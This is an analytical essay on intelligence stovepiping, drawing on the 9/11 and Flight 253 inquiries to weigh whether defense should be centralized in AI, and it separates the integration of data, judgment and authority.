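# Stovepiped intelligence and the case for centralized defensive AI

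## Stovepiping and the argument for integration

Stovepiping occurs when information moves up and down inside one agency but does not reach other agencies that need it. The term compares the agency to a stove with its own chimney, because reports rise from the officers who collect them to the head of the agency. It is used most often about American intelligence and police work, where many agencies collect information about the same threats for different purposes. The best-known example is from before the attack of September 11, 2001, when several US agencies held separate clues about the hijackers and did not connect them.

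Many officials concluded from that failure that defense works better when someone brings data, judgment and authority together. A more recent version of this argument would give the job to a defensive AI, meaning an AI system that detects, assesses or counters threats, with or without authority to act. But a government can unify one of the three and leave the others scattered.

### Why information stays inside one agency

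Some of the reasons are legal. *How to Do It?*, the chapter on reorganization in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, traced stovepipes to the way the US government divides responsibility. The director of central intelligence commanded CIA staff abroad, the secretary of defense would not let anyone else convey orders to military forces, and the Justice Department decided whether to seek an arrest warrant. Each department therefore needed its own intelligence staff to support its duties. The commissioners wrote that it was hard to break down stovepipes when so many stoves were "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their own".

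Secrecy rules add to the separation. Under the need-to-know rule, agencies release classified material only after someone in the executive branch determines that the recipient requires that specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. This official test appears in *need-to-know*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged that the rule exists to protect against spies, but objected that it assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The commission also found that officers risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much and nothing for sharing too little.

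A hypothetical case shows why advance knowledge is hard to get. A laundry tells the city police that someone has stolen four uniforms belonging to the local water company, and the police record a petty theft. The same week, the state vehicle registry records the sale of a retired water company van that still has the company's logo on its doors. Stolen clothing reports and sales of old company vans are both routine, so neither record would prompt an investigation on its own. Together, they raise the possibility that someone plans to drive up to a reservoir posing as a repair crew.

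Under a strict need-to-know rule, a police officer who wanted the registry's file would have to explain why it mattered, which she could do only if she had already seen it. The registry clerk has the same problem with the theft report. Each agency has handled its own record correctly, and nobody has been lazy or secretive.

One attempted remedy is the fusion center, a state or local office where police and federal agencies pool and analyze threat information. An officer who knows about the uniforms might then work in the same room as one who can look up the van. The legal definition, which appears alongside *Information sharing incentives* in the U.S. Code, is looser. It covers any "collaborative effort of 2 or more" federal, state, local or tribal agencies that combines resources, expertise or information to detect, prevent or respond to criminal or terrorist activity. An arrangement can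 meet that definition without a shared database.

### Data, judgment and authority

Calls for "integration" or for "connecting the dots" run together three changes that a government can make separately:

- Integration of data lets one analyst or system search the records of many agencies.
- Integration of judgment has one body weigh all the evidence and reach one assessment.
- Integration of authority gives one body the power to assign tasks and act across agencies.

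If the state in the example integrates only its data, any police analyst can search the vehicle registry and any registry clerk can search theft reports. But no one has the duty to look, so the match may go unnoticed. Or two people may notice it and disagree about what it means. If the police analyst reports a coincidence and the water company's security office reports a threat, the governor receives both memos with no way to choose between them. The White House was once in roughly that position. Individual agencies, chiefly the CIA and the FBI, used to send the president their own assessments of the terrorist threat, and the White House had to reconcile them, according to ODNI's *History*, an archived account of the post-2001 reforms by the office that leads the US intelligence agencies.

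Now suppose the state integrates only its agencies' judgments. The governor appoints a threat committee, each agency sends it a weekly summary, and the committee issues a single agreed assessment. The police summary leaves out four stolen uniforms because the theft seems too minor to report to a governor, and the registry has nothing to report. The committee therefore issues its assessment without knowing about the reservoir. All agencies that exchange only finished reports run this risk, because the collecting agency decides what to report before anyone else can see the information. The 9/11 Commission described this practice as the Cold War norm and thought it had worked well enough for counting Soviet tanks and missiles.

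If the state has authority alone, its security coordinator can order police to the reservoir gate and make the water company change its passes within the hour. But she knows of no reason to do either, because no one has told her about the uniforms or the van.

Even an analysis center that holds both records and reaches the right conclusion might only send the water company a letter, which the company sets aside until its next budget year. The 9/11 Commission was concerned with this kind of gap. It held that popular labels such as "information sharing" described "the symptoms, not the disease", and that the underlying problem was that no one was firmly in charge of a case, able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign work across agencies and follow it through. It also distinguished joint action, in which people from several agencies define the problem together from the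 start, from cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks the others for help.

### Central store or searchable network

A government that wants to integrate data can choose between two basic designs. In a central store, every agency copies its records into one database. In a searchable network, each agency keeps its own database and lets authorized people elsewhere search it.

A central store puts the theft report and the van sale in the same place, so a program can compare every new record with every old one overnight, even if no one suspects anything. But agencies must keep sending updates or the copies become outdated, and an intruder who gets into the store can reach everything in it. The store can also become a single point of failure, a component whose error, capture or outage disables the whole defense.

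The 9/11 Commission recommended a "trusted information network", an idea it credited to a task force that the Markle Foundation had assembled from specialists in security, technology and law. When writing a report, an officer would separate the information from the sources and methods behind it, and put the information in the most shareable form that still made sense. Many people could then find that version, and anyone who needed more could ask for it. Requests would be granted or refused under the network's rules, and the system would log who had made them. Security would depend on controlling access to each piece of data, whereas older systems controlled access to the whole network.

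Searching a network still requires someone to think of the search. A police analyst who types in the water company's name finds the van, but she needs a reason to type it. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the questions might never be asked unless experts at the edge of the network could easily discover the clues that prompt them. A program that continuously searched all the databases would remove much of this difference between the designs, since it could look for matches without waiting for a human hunch. An AI system able to read every agency's files therefore does not strictly need them all in one place.

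### The institutions built after 2001

President George W. Bush announced the Terrorist Threat Integration Center in January 2003. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), it opened that May with about three dozen people on loan from other agencies. In August 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, Bush folded it by executive order into a new National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which pools and analyzes terrorism intelligence from all agencies. That December, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which gave the NCTC a statutory basis and created a Director of National Intelligence, whose office leads and coordinates the intelligence agencies. States and cities were meanwhile setting up their own fusion centers, more than 40 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* (2008). An August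 2007 law required the Department of Homeland Security to support them with advice, training and, where practicable, its own analysts.

These bodies combined data, judgment and authority to different degrees, and the first center was the least balanced. The White House fact sheet *Strengthening Intelligence to Better Protect America* (2003) said the center would have "unfettered access" to all terrorist threat intelligence, from raw reports to finished assessments, and would be responsible for comprehensive threat assessments. It would have no independent authority to collect intelligence or run operations. The counterterrorism units of the FBI and CIA were to share a building with the new center but keep reporting through their own chains of command.

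Congress went further toward centralization with the NCTC, but set limits. The U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center* section makes it the "central and shared knowledge bank" on known and suspected terrorists, and the primary organization for analyzing terrorism intelligence, except intelligence on purely domestic terrorism. Other departments may still make their own threat assessments. The center may draw up plans and assign roles to agencies, but its director "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations". If an agency objects to its assignment, the Director of National Intelligence settles the matter, and the head of the agency can appeal to the president.

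Most of this follows the 9/11 Commission's design, which left operations to the agencies. But the commissioners also wanted the center's head to have a say in who led the counterterrorism units at the CIA, the FBI and elsewhere, so that the center's authority would not be mostly on paper. The section of law that establishes the center does not grant this power.

The 2004 act, which people often cite as the great centralizing reform of American intelligence, included both centralized and distributed designs for data. Alongside the NCTC's central knowledge bank, Congress also required the president to build a wider "information sharing environment" for terrorism information, linking federal, state, local and tribal bodies and the private sector. Congress stated a preference for a "decentralized, distributed, and coordinated" environment with no single points of failure, in which analysts could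 do the full range of their work without centralizing the information.

The arrangement is still changing. In July 2026 the acting Director of National Intelligence (DNI), Bill Pulte, announced a 30 percent cut in ODNI's staff (DiMolfetta 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). His successor, Jay Clayton, has since asked some dismissed employees to come back, according to an NBC News report relayed by Political Wire (2026, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*). Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November, Isenstadt and Curi reported that he would run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent head (2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Putting several offices under one person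 concentrates authority but does not merge their databases. Congress prohibits the director of the NCTC, one level below the DNI, from holding any other job in the executive branch.

### The argument for a central defensive AI

Advocates rarely set out the whole case in order. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Defenses fail because knowledge is split. Before an attack, different agencies hold facts that would reveal the plan to anyone who saw them together.
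2. Joining that knowledge prevents attacks. Someone who sees the facts together recognizes the plan in time, and someone acts on it.
3. AI can join the knowledge better than people can, because it can read far more records and compare them faster.
4. The gain outweighs the new risks that come with joining.
5. Therefore governments should centralize defense in AI.

Much of the intelligence profession accepts the opening premise. In *The mosaic of homeland security intelligence*, an essay in the CIA's in-house journal, Chastain argues from the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the September 11 attacks that terrorism succeeds partly because of information gaps between the institutions meant to stop it. Official inquiries supply the main evidence, because investigators can reconstruct who knew what and when. But these inquiries work backward from an attack, so testing the premise also requires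 cases where agencies shared their information and still failed, and plots that police stopped while information was still divided.

Other kinds of evidence bear on whether pooling information prevents attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, fusion centers were based on the reasoning that combining streams of information would give a more accurate picture of risks. Auditors have examined what the centers and the national reforms produced. In policing and cybersecurity, where incidents are common enough to count, researchers can measure whether pooling data changed the outcome. Experimenters can give each member of a group different facts and see whether the group finds the answer that requires all of them. Detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, addresses how many innocent buyers of old vans a pooled system will flag for every real attacker.

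The natural way to test the premise about AI is to compare AI systems with human analysts on the same task. Whether AI would fix the problem also depends on why the knowledge was split. If analysts were allowed to search the vehicle registry but never had time, software that searches all day fixes the problem. But a law that barred analysts from the registry would also bar the software until the law changes.

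Evidence about the risks of centralization comes from a different set of failures: leaks by people with wide access, outages, abuses of power, and correlated errors. Correlated errors are mistakes that several analysts or systems make together because they share data, training or assumptions. The 9/11 Commission raised the concern about power against its own proposal, warning that a clear centralization of authority over counterterrorism "may concentrate too much power in one place".

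The premises do not compare a single central AI system with several systems searching a distributed network, which would also combine knowledge. Anyone arguing for the central system has to show that it would do better. "Centralize" can also mean integrating data, judgment or authority. An AI integrates data if it matches the uniforms to the van and passes the match to a human analyst. It integrates judgment if its assessment becomes the government's only assessment, and authority if it can send police to the reservoir. Evidence that the matching works does not settle whether the same system should command the police.

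## What the September 11 inquiries found

Four official inquiries reconstructed what US agencies knew before September 11, 2001. The first, a Joint Inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees, appeared in December 2002, as Zenko notes in *Top Ten Findings of the CIA Inspector General's Report on 9/11*. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004. The other two were internal investigations by inspectors general, finished at the Justice Department in November 2004 and at the CIA in June 2005.

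All four inquiries examined the case of two hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. Joint Inquiry staff found that both men had come to the attention of US intelligence before they boarded American Airlines Flight 77, which crashed into the Pentagon. Their case is the best evidence that divided knowledge helped the attack succeed, but parts of it point to other causes.

### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

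The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was the first agency to find two of the future hijackers. By early 1999 it had recorded conversations that tied both men to a suspected al Qaeda facility in the Middle East. *Hijacker Chats Years Before 9/11 Detailed*, published by OODA Loop, reports a congressional finding that the NSA did not pass this on to other agencies. Late that year, NSA analysts learned that several members of "an operational cadre" planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. This time they reported what they had learned, but they gave only the first names Nawaf, Khalid and Salem.

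According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the NSA could have used its own database to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid al Mihdhar. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from customers such as the CIA, and no one asked it to identify him. With the full name, the State Department would have found that Hazmi had a US visa, issued in the same Saudi city and on almost the same day as Mihdhar's.

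The CIA worked out that "Khalid" was Khalid al Mihdhar, learned that he had a US visa, and tracked him from Yemen to Kuala Lumpur, where he arrived on January 5, 2000. Three days later he flew to Bangkok with Hazmi and a third man. Word reached CIA officers there too late, and the travelers disappeared into the city. On January 14 the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his bosses that officials were still tracking the men, but the commission found no evidence that anyone was. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles the next day.

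The FBI came close to learning about the visa. On January 5, an FBI officer on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to the bureau about the men's travel. It was never sent, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). The same day, another officer at the center cabled colleagues that the FBI had received the information. The inspector general's team could not establish whether this was true and found no sign that anyone had checked. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the FBI never received the information.

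In early March, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. The inquiries disagree about who read their cable. According to the Joint Inquiry's *CIA/FBI Failures in Regard to Two of the September 11 Hijackers*, CIA headquarters did not read it. The commission found that several people in the al Qaeda unit opened it and did nothing. The CIA inspector general's team counted 50 to 60 people who read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel between January and March. These readers included FBI and NSA officers working at the CIA, so some people from agencies thought to be uninformed had seen part of the record, though not necessarily the Bangkok cable.

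None of these readers put either man on TIPOFF, the State Department watchlist that consular officers and border inspectors used. The two settled in San Diego, where from May 2000 they associated with an FBI informant, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) recounts.

### The meeting of June 11, 2001

In October 2000, al Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. The following January, an informant working with both the CIA and the FBI identified a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as "Khallad", a Bin Ladin lieutenant who had helped direct the bombing. The identification tied Mihdhar to a man the FBI was investigating for murder, but the bureau's lead investigators did not learn of it until after September 11.

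The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* attributes the gap partly to language. The FBI agent on the scene did not speak the informant's languages, and his CIA colleague and friend usually did not translate because the meetings had to be short. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI agent could not see. The commissioners used the episode to show that such gaps can open even between people who want to cooperate.

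That June, an FBI analyst and a CIA analyst, whom the commission called "Jane" and "Dave", went to New York to meet the FBI agents on the *Cole* case. Jane showed them surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. Jane knew little beyond some NSA reports that tied Mihdhar to the suspected facility in the Middle East. She didn't mention the reports because they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission.

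Dave knew far more, including that Mihdhar had a US visa and had given New York as his destination, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and that a source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. Jane later said she had assumed he would speak up if he had answers. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem that people can solve only by combining facts they hold separately.

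Dave told investigators that he stayed silent because, as a CIA analyst, he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The Joint Inquiry also recorded him as saying that the visa and travel information did not "mean anything" to him. Permission to share would have removed the first obstacle but not the second, since people rarely volunteer a fact that seems unimportant to them.

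Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar obtained a new US visa. On June 18, the government granted Hazmi the extension of stay he had requested eleven months earlier. Mihdhar flew back to New York on July 4.

### The wall and the late search

The warning on Jane's NSA reports was one of several barriers between intelligence and criminal investigations that officials came to call "the wall". The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* traces these barriers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which set up a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Judges read the law as allowing a search only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants.

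In 1994, the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames for espionage. Lawyers in the Justice Department's intelligence office worried that prosecutors had been too close to the intelligence investigation and that a judge might rule against the government. In July 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors but regulated how it did so.

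In practice, the rules became much stricter than what was written. The intelligence office made itself the only channel to prosecutors, although the procedures gave it no such role. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Agents came to believe they could not share FISA material with colleagues working on criminal cases, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that the FBI was not sharing information as the procedures intended.

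Witnesses and investigators later disagreed about how much the wall mattered. OODA Loop reported that Attorney General John Ashcroft told the commission it was the most important structural obstacle to preventing the attacks. The commission's own staff disputed his account in a monograph summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2009), arguing that the 1995 policies did not apply to CIA and NSA information. But the staff agreed that officials had misunderstood the policies widely enough to reduce sharing. In practice, much of the wall consisted of mistaken beliefs about the law. A computer system that applied the rules as agents understood them in 2001 would have enforced those mistakes automatically.

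The wall also hampered the search for the two men. In July 2001 a CIA official asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to review the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. On August 21 she found the old cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and immediately saw why it mattered. The next day, immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. By August 24 both men were on the TIPOFF list.

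Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar, but she marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. When one of the *Cole* investigators wanted to join the search, she told him that the wall barred criminal agents from taking part and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". In fact, he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the NSA had already approved sharing its information with him.

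The job went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York records and the hotel named on Mihdhar's entry form, and on September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles. The commissioners thought a larger and better search might have found the men, who were using their real names, but only with luck as well as skill. By this stage the FBI had the essential information, but it treated the search as routine because the people handling it did not see how urgent it was.

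### The Phoenix memo and Moussaoui

Two other leads came from FBI field offices. In July 2001, an agent in Phoenix wrote that an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona, and that Bin Ladin might be sending them. He wanted headquarters to compile a list of flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before September 11, and the New York office, which also received it, took no action.

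The memo's author was more worried about explosives on planes than about suicide pilots. The commissioners did not think that following his advice would have uncovered the plot, but they thought it might have made the FBI more alert to the case of Zacarias Moussaoui.

Moussaoui came to the attention of the FBI's Minneapolis office in mid-August because he knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The agent on the case suspected him of planning a hijacking. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa, but the FBI still needed a warrant to search his laptop. Headquarters saw too little evidence for a criminal warrant, and a FISA warrant required evidence that he was an agent of a foreign power. The French government linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but headquarters did not consider this enough.

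According to the Joint Inquiry, the FBI's Minneapolis office and its headquarters both misunderstood the law. They thought they had to connect Moussaoui to a "recognized" foreign power, and Minneapolis spent time trying to tie the Chechen rebels to al Qaeda. The Justice Department's inspector general found it unclear whether the FBI had enough evidence, and found no intentional misconduct.

Better evidence existed, but nobody in Minneapolis had it. On September 13, the British government received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan, and passed it on the same day. The FBI also learned after the attacks that Ahmed Ressam, a captured terrorist who was already cooperating with investigators, could identify Moussaoui from the Afghan camps. The commissioners believed either piece of information would have ended the argument over the warrant. The Ressam lead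 shows how pooling intelligence could help, because one part of the government held a witness whom another part needed.

News of Moussaoui's arrest passed from the FBI to the head of the CIA faster than it rose through the FBI itself, the reverse of what stovepiping would predict. CIA staff told their director, George Tenet, about Moussaoui on August 23 in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet regarded it as an FBI case and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until September 11.

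### What went wrong in ten missed opportunities

The commission listed, in chronological order, ten "operational opportunities" that the CIA and FBI had missed. The grouping below, by what went wrong, is an interpretation and not the commission's.

| What went wrong | Missed opportunities |
|---|---|
| Not passed on | **January 2000:** The CIA did not tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa or put him on the watchlist.<br>**January 2001:** The CIA did not tell the FBI that Khallad had been in Kuala Lumpur with Mihdhar.<br>**May 2001:** A CIA official reread the cables but did not tell the FBI about the visa, Hazmi's travel or Khallad.<br>**June 2001:** CIA and FBI officials did not give the *Cole* investigators all the relevant information. |
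| Received but not noticed | **March 2000:** The CIA did not act on the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles.<br>**August 2001:** The CIA did not connect reports about "Mukhtar" with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. |
| Not understood | **August 2001:** The FBI did not see the significance of Mihdhar and Hazmi's possible arrival.<br>**August 2001:** FBI headquarters did not see the significance of Moussaoui's training and beliefs. |
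| Owned by no one | **January 2000:** The CIA made no plan to follow Mihdhar and his companions across borders.<br>**August 2001:** The CIA and FBI did not connect Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui with warnings of an imminent attack. |

Some of these could be classified differently. The March 2000 cable, for example, also never reached the FBI, and counting it as information not passed on would make the split five to five.

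The "Mukhtar" case took place entirely inside the CIA. In the spring of 2001, its officers began analyzing reports about a man called Mukhtar who seemed to be planning attacks. In June, a source reported that a man whom the CIA took to be Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, was sending recruits to the United States. On August 28, the al Qaeda unit received a cable giving Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar, but nobody connected him to the earlier reports about Mukhtar. The branch responsible for Mohammed captured fugitives and did no analysis. The CIA inspector general's team found that managers at the Counterterrorist Center had reinforced the separation between its units.

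A shared database would have helped most with the four facts that nobody passed on, if someone at the FBI had searched for them. It would have helped less with most of the other failures, because the agency that needed to act already had the information. An AI system that compared each new report with all the old ones might well have matched the two uses of "Mukhtar". It would have had more trouble settling the Moussaoui dispute, because Minneapolis and headquarters had much the same facts and disagreed about what they meant.

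### The commission's diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It classed poor information sharing as a management failure and considered it, like the failure to "connect the dots", a symptom of a larger problem. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs for a patient with no attending physician.

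The commissioners used "imagination" to mean routine analysis of how an attack might be carried out. The Counterterrorist Center had never analyzed how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon, so it had no list of warning signs for such an attack and did not ask other agencies to watch for suspected terrorists taking flying lessons. Tenet heard about Moussaoui, but the government's warnings did not change. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks, but the commissioners wrote that these "were not really tried" against al Qaeda.

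The policy failure was that neither President Clinton nor President Bush took major action against al Qaeda's base in Afghanistan. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, admitted that even adopting his advice immediately would not have prevented the September 11 attacks.

The aviation watchlists show how shared data could be useless to an agency with weak capabilities. Before the attacks, TIPOFF held about 60,000 names, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 12 on its "no-fly" list. The FAA had access to some of the TIPOFF data but apparently found it too difficult to use. Its longtime head of civil aviation security testified that he had not heard of TIPOFF until a commission hearing in January 2004. Mihdhar and Hazmi had been on the TIPOFF list for 18 days when they boarded their flight.

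### Why the inquiries disagreed about the cause

The inquiries mostly agreed on what had happened but agreed less on why the CIA had kept information from the FBI. The Joint Inquiry blamed differences in the agencies' missions, legal powers and cultures. It argued that the CIA's efforts to protect its sources and methods had made officers reluctant to share.

The CIA Office of Inspector General concluded that the basic problem was poor implementation, guidance and oversight of existing arrangements for sharing information, not reluctance to share it. The Counterterrorist Center had officers on loan from the FBI, the NSA, the aviation agency and the State Department. Many CIA managers expected these officers to keep their home agencies informed, but most of the officers thought they were there to do the center's work, and had neither the time nor the duty to report back. Nobody had put their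 responsibilities in writing. NSA managers had also offered to let the center send someone to go through raw transcripts of intercepted conversations. The center sent one officer for a short time in 2000 and said it lacked the resources to send more.

The Justice Department's inspector general put more weight on failures at the FBI, the agency receiving the information. His office found that the FBI had missed at least five chances to find the two hijackers, and blamed bureaucratic obstacles, communication breakdowns and a lack of urgency, according to OODA Loop's *Report Details F.B.I.'s Failure on 2 Hijackers*. The obstacles it listed included poor procedures for recording what the CIA had sent and FBI employees who did not understand how the CIA reported information.

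These differences partly reflect what each inquiry set out to do. Congress had asked the CIA's inspector general whether individual employees should be rewarded or held accountable, so his team looked for people who had not done their jobs. The team criticized Tenet for never producing a strategic plan against al Qaeda. Tenet objected in a letter, quoted by Courthouse News, that there was "not one shred of evidence" that his officials had misunderstood the threat or failed to act.

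Neither reluctance nor bad management explains every episode. The message that an FBI officer drafted in January 2000 fits the inspector general's account of bad management, since he was trying to share and the process failed. Dave's belief that he could not answer the FBI's questions fits the Joint Inquiry's account of reluctance. The difference affects the remedy. An agency that does not want to share will also resist putting its files into a common system, while one that mismanages sharing may contribute its files willingly but assign nobody to read them.

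### Could sharing have stopped the attacks?

The commissioners did not think watchlisting alone was likely to have prevented the attacks. Al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the United States, and neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was one of the pilots. Surveillance might have achieved more if the FBI had been patient, but the agencies might have judged it too risky to leave the men free.

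The commissioners rejected the claim by many FBI witnesses that agents could only have followed Mihdhar onto the plane. The government could have held Mihdhar and Hazmi for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. Questioning them might have led to other hijackers, and their detention alone might have derailed the plan. Publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might also have derailed it.

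The CIA inspector general's team was similarly cautious. It found no "silver bullet" that would have let the intelligence agencies predict or prevent the attacks. It concluded that access to all the available information could have given officers better context for judging the warnings of that spring and summer. That conclusion supports pooling intelligence, but it doesn't establish that pooling would have prevented the attacks. The commissioners warned that hindsight makes the important clues look more obvious than they were.

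### The millennium alert

The commission described one period when sharing worked, the last weeks of December 1999. Jordanian authorities had arrested 16 terrorists who were planning bombings, and on December 14 US Customs officers caught Ressam bringing explosives from Canada for an attack on Los Angeles airport. Information then flowed widely, even to local police departments and airport managers who had never seen such material.

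The FBI shared information more freely during the millennium alert, without any new database. The group that Clarke chaired met daily, and FBI officials briefed cabinet-level officials in person. Samuel Berger, the national security advisor, said the FBI officials found it hard to hold back information in front of such senior people. Public worry about terrorism and the Y2K computer bug also helped. When the alert ended, the FBI went back to saying little about its investigations.

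The episode is weaker evidence for sharing than it appears, because Ressam was arrested before most of the emergency cooperation took place, and the commission found that the national alert apparently played no part in his arrest. Officers at the port had noticed that he was nervous, and the Customs inspector who sent him for closer questioning credited her "training and experience".

The CIA also lost track of Mihdhar during the same few weeks. It had told the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, about the gathering in Kuala Lumpur, and the FBI understood that the CIA would let it know if a connection to the United States emerged. Mihdhar's US visa was such a connection, but a clerical failure at a lower level kept the message about it from leaving the CIA, even though senior officials were sharing information unusually freely.

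### What the commission recommended

The 9/11 Commission's main remedy was the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), modeled on the Pentagon's Joint Staff but with the intelligence and planning branches combined. The commission illustrated the idea with a case much like Mihdhar's, in which the NSA learns that a suspected terrorist is traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The center's analysts work out who he is and where he may go next. The center then assigns tasks to the CIA overseas, Homeland Security at the border and the FBI at home, and checks that each follows through.

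A single center would take charge of a case like the one in January 2000, which no one was responsible for, although the agencies would still carry out the operations. The commissioners also wanted a single center because at least four separate units were analyzing terrorism by 2004, and there were too few experienced analysts to staff them all.

The September 11 commission preferred a searchable network to a central data store. Its design centralized planning and pooled analysis but left data and operations distributed. People who cite September 11 to argue for one system that holds all the data and directs the response are going beyond what the commission recommended.

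The commissioners warned about concentrated power even in this more limited center, and considered it the center's most serious disadvantage. They wanted a law or executive order to define the extent of the center's authority over other agencies.

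## Later cases: failure despite sharing, and failure because of it

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended toward Detroit. His bomb caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), created after September 11 to pool terrorism intelligence, had a record on Abdulmutallab. Its analysts also had access to other reports that would have shown why he was dangerous, but they did not connect this information.

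### What each agency held on Abdulmutallab

The State Department had the clearest warning. On November 18, Abdulmutallab's father told officers at the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of religious extremists. The son planned to spend seven years in Yemen studying Islamic law. The father named no extremists and did not link his son to terrorism, according to the Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010). The panel consisted of four current and former officials, led by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA.

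Two days later the embassy cabled the warning to the NCTC, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. A State Department officer also checked whether the son had a visa, but left one letter out of his name. The search program didn't allow for misspellings, so the check missed his valid US visa.

On November 23 the NCTC entered Abdulmutallab in TIDE, its central database of known and suspected terrorists. Every night the NCTC sends an extract from TIDE to the Terrorist Screening Center, which supplies watchlists to border and airport officers. A name goes into the extract only if the evidence meets the "reasonable suspicion" standard. *Sharing and Analyzing Information to Prevent Terrorism* (Travers, 2010) explains that the embassy's cable had only one general sentence about possible ties to extremists in Yemen. Under the rules, officials were not supposed to nominate people merely described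 as extremists, so his name did not go into the extract.

The intelligence agencies also knew that al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the group's branch in Yemen, intended to act against the United States. The director of national intelligence and the head of the NCTC told senators that the agencies had a partial name and an indication that a Nigerian was involved (Blair and Leiter (2010), in *Intelligence Reform*). The CIA had a report on the case but did not send it out until after the attack. A message linking Abdulmutallab to Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in Yemen, never reached the CIA officers working on his case.

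The father's warning did reach US border officers, who planned to question Abdulmutallab when he landed.

### The Senate's fourteen points of failure

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure. The table keeps the committee's numbering but groups the points by type, which the committee did not do.

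| Type of failure | Points of failure |
|---|---|
| Reports did not reach people | **3.** The CIA did not send reports to all the CIA offices that needed them.<br>**5.** The CIA did not send out a key report until after the attack.<br>**8.** An FBI analyst could not open all the relevant reports. |
| People did not search for reports or connect them | **4.** A CIA regional division did not search databases that held related reports.<br>**6.** An office in the CIA's Counterterrorism Center ran too narrow a name search.<br>**7.** Analysts at the same center did not connect the reports.<br>**9.** The NCTC's intelligence analysts did not connect them either.<br>**10.** The NCTC's watchlisting office did no further research. |
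| Both of the above | **12.** Analysts did not connect reports that partly identified Abdulmutallab, or make sure that others received them. |
| Officials did not act on what they had | **1.** The State Department did not revoke his visa.<br>**2.** Officials did not put him on a watchlist.<br>**13.** The NSA did not nominate him, because it had only partly identified him. |
| Attention was elsewhere | **11.** The NSA did not pursue possible chances to collect more.<br>**14.** Analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen. |

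Undelivered reports account for three of the fourteen points in 2009, or four with the mixed case, compared with four of the ten missed opportunities listed by the 9/11 Commission. The largest group of points in 2009 involves people who could have found the reports but did not. Some had poor tools, such as the CIA's regional division, which was responsible for finding terrorism reports but lacked the software to do it well.

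### Did the agencies share what they knew?

In January 2010, the White House published its own review, led by the president's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan. The reviewers found that officials had failed to "identify, correlate, and fuse into a coherent story" the intelligence the government held. They did not think poor sharing had contributed, because the analysts and watchlist staff who needed the reports could open them.

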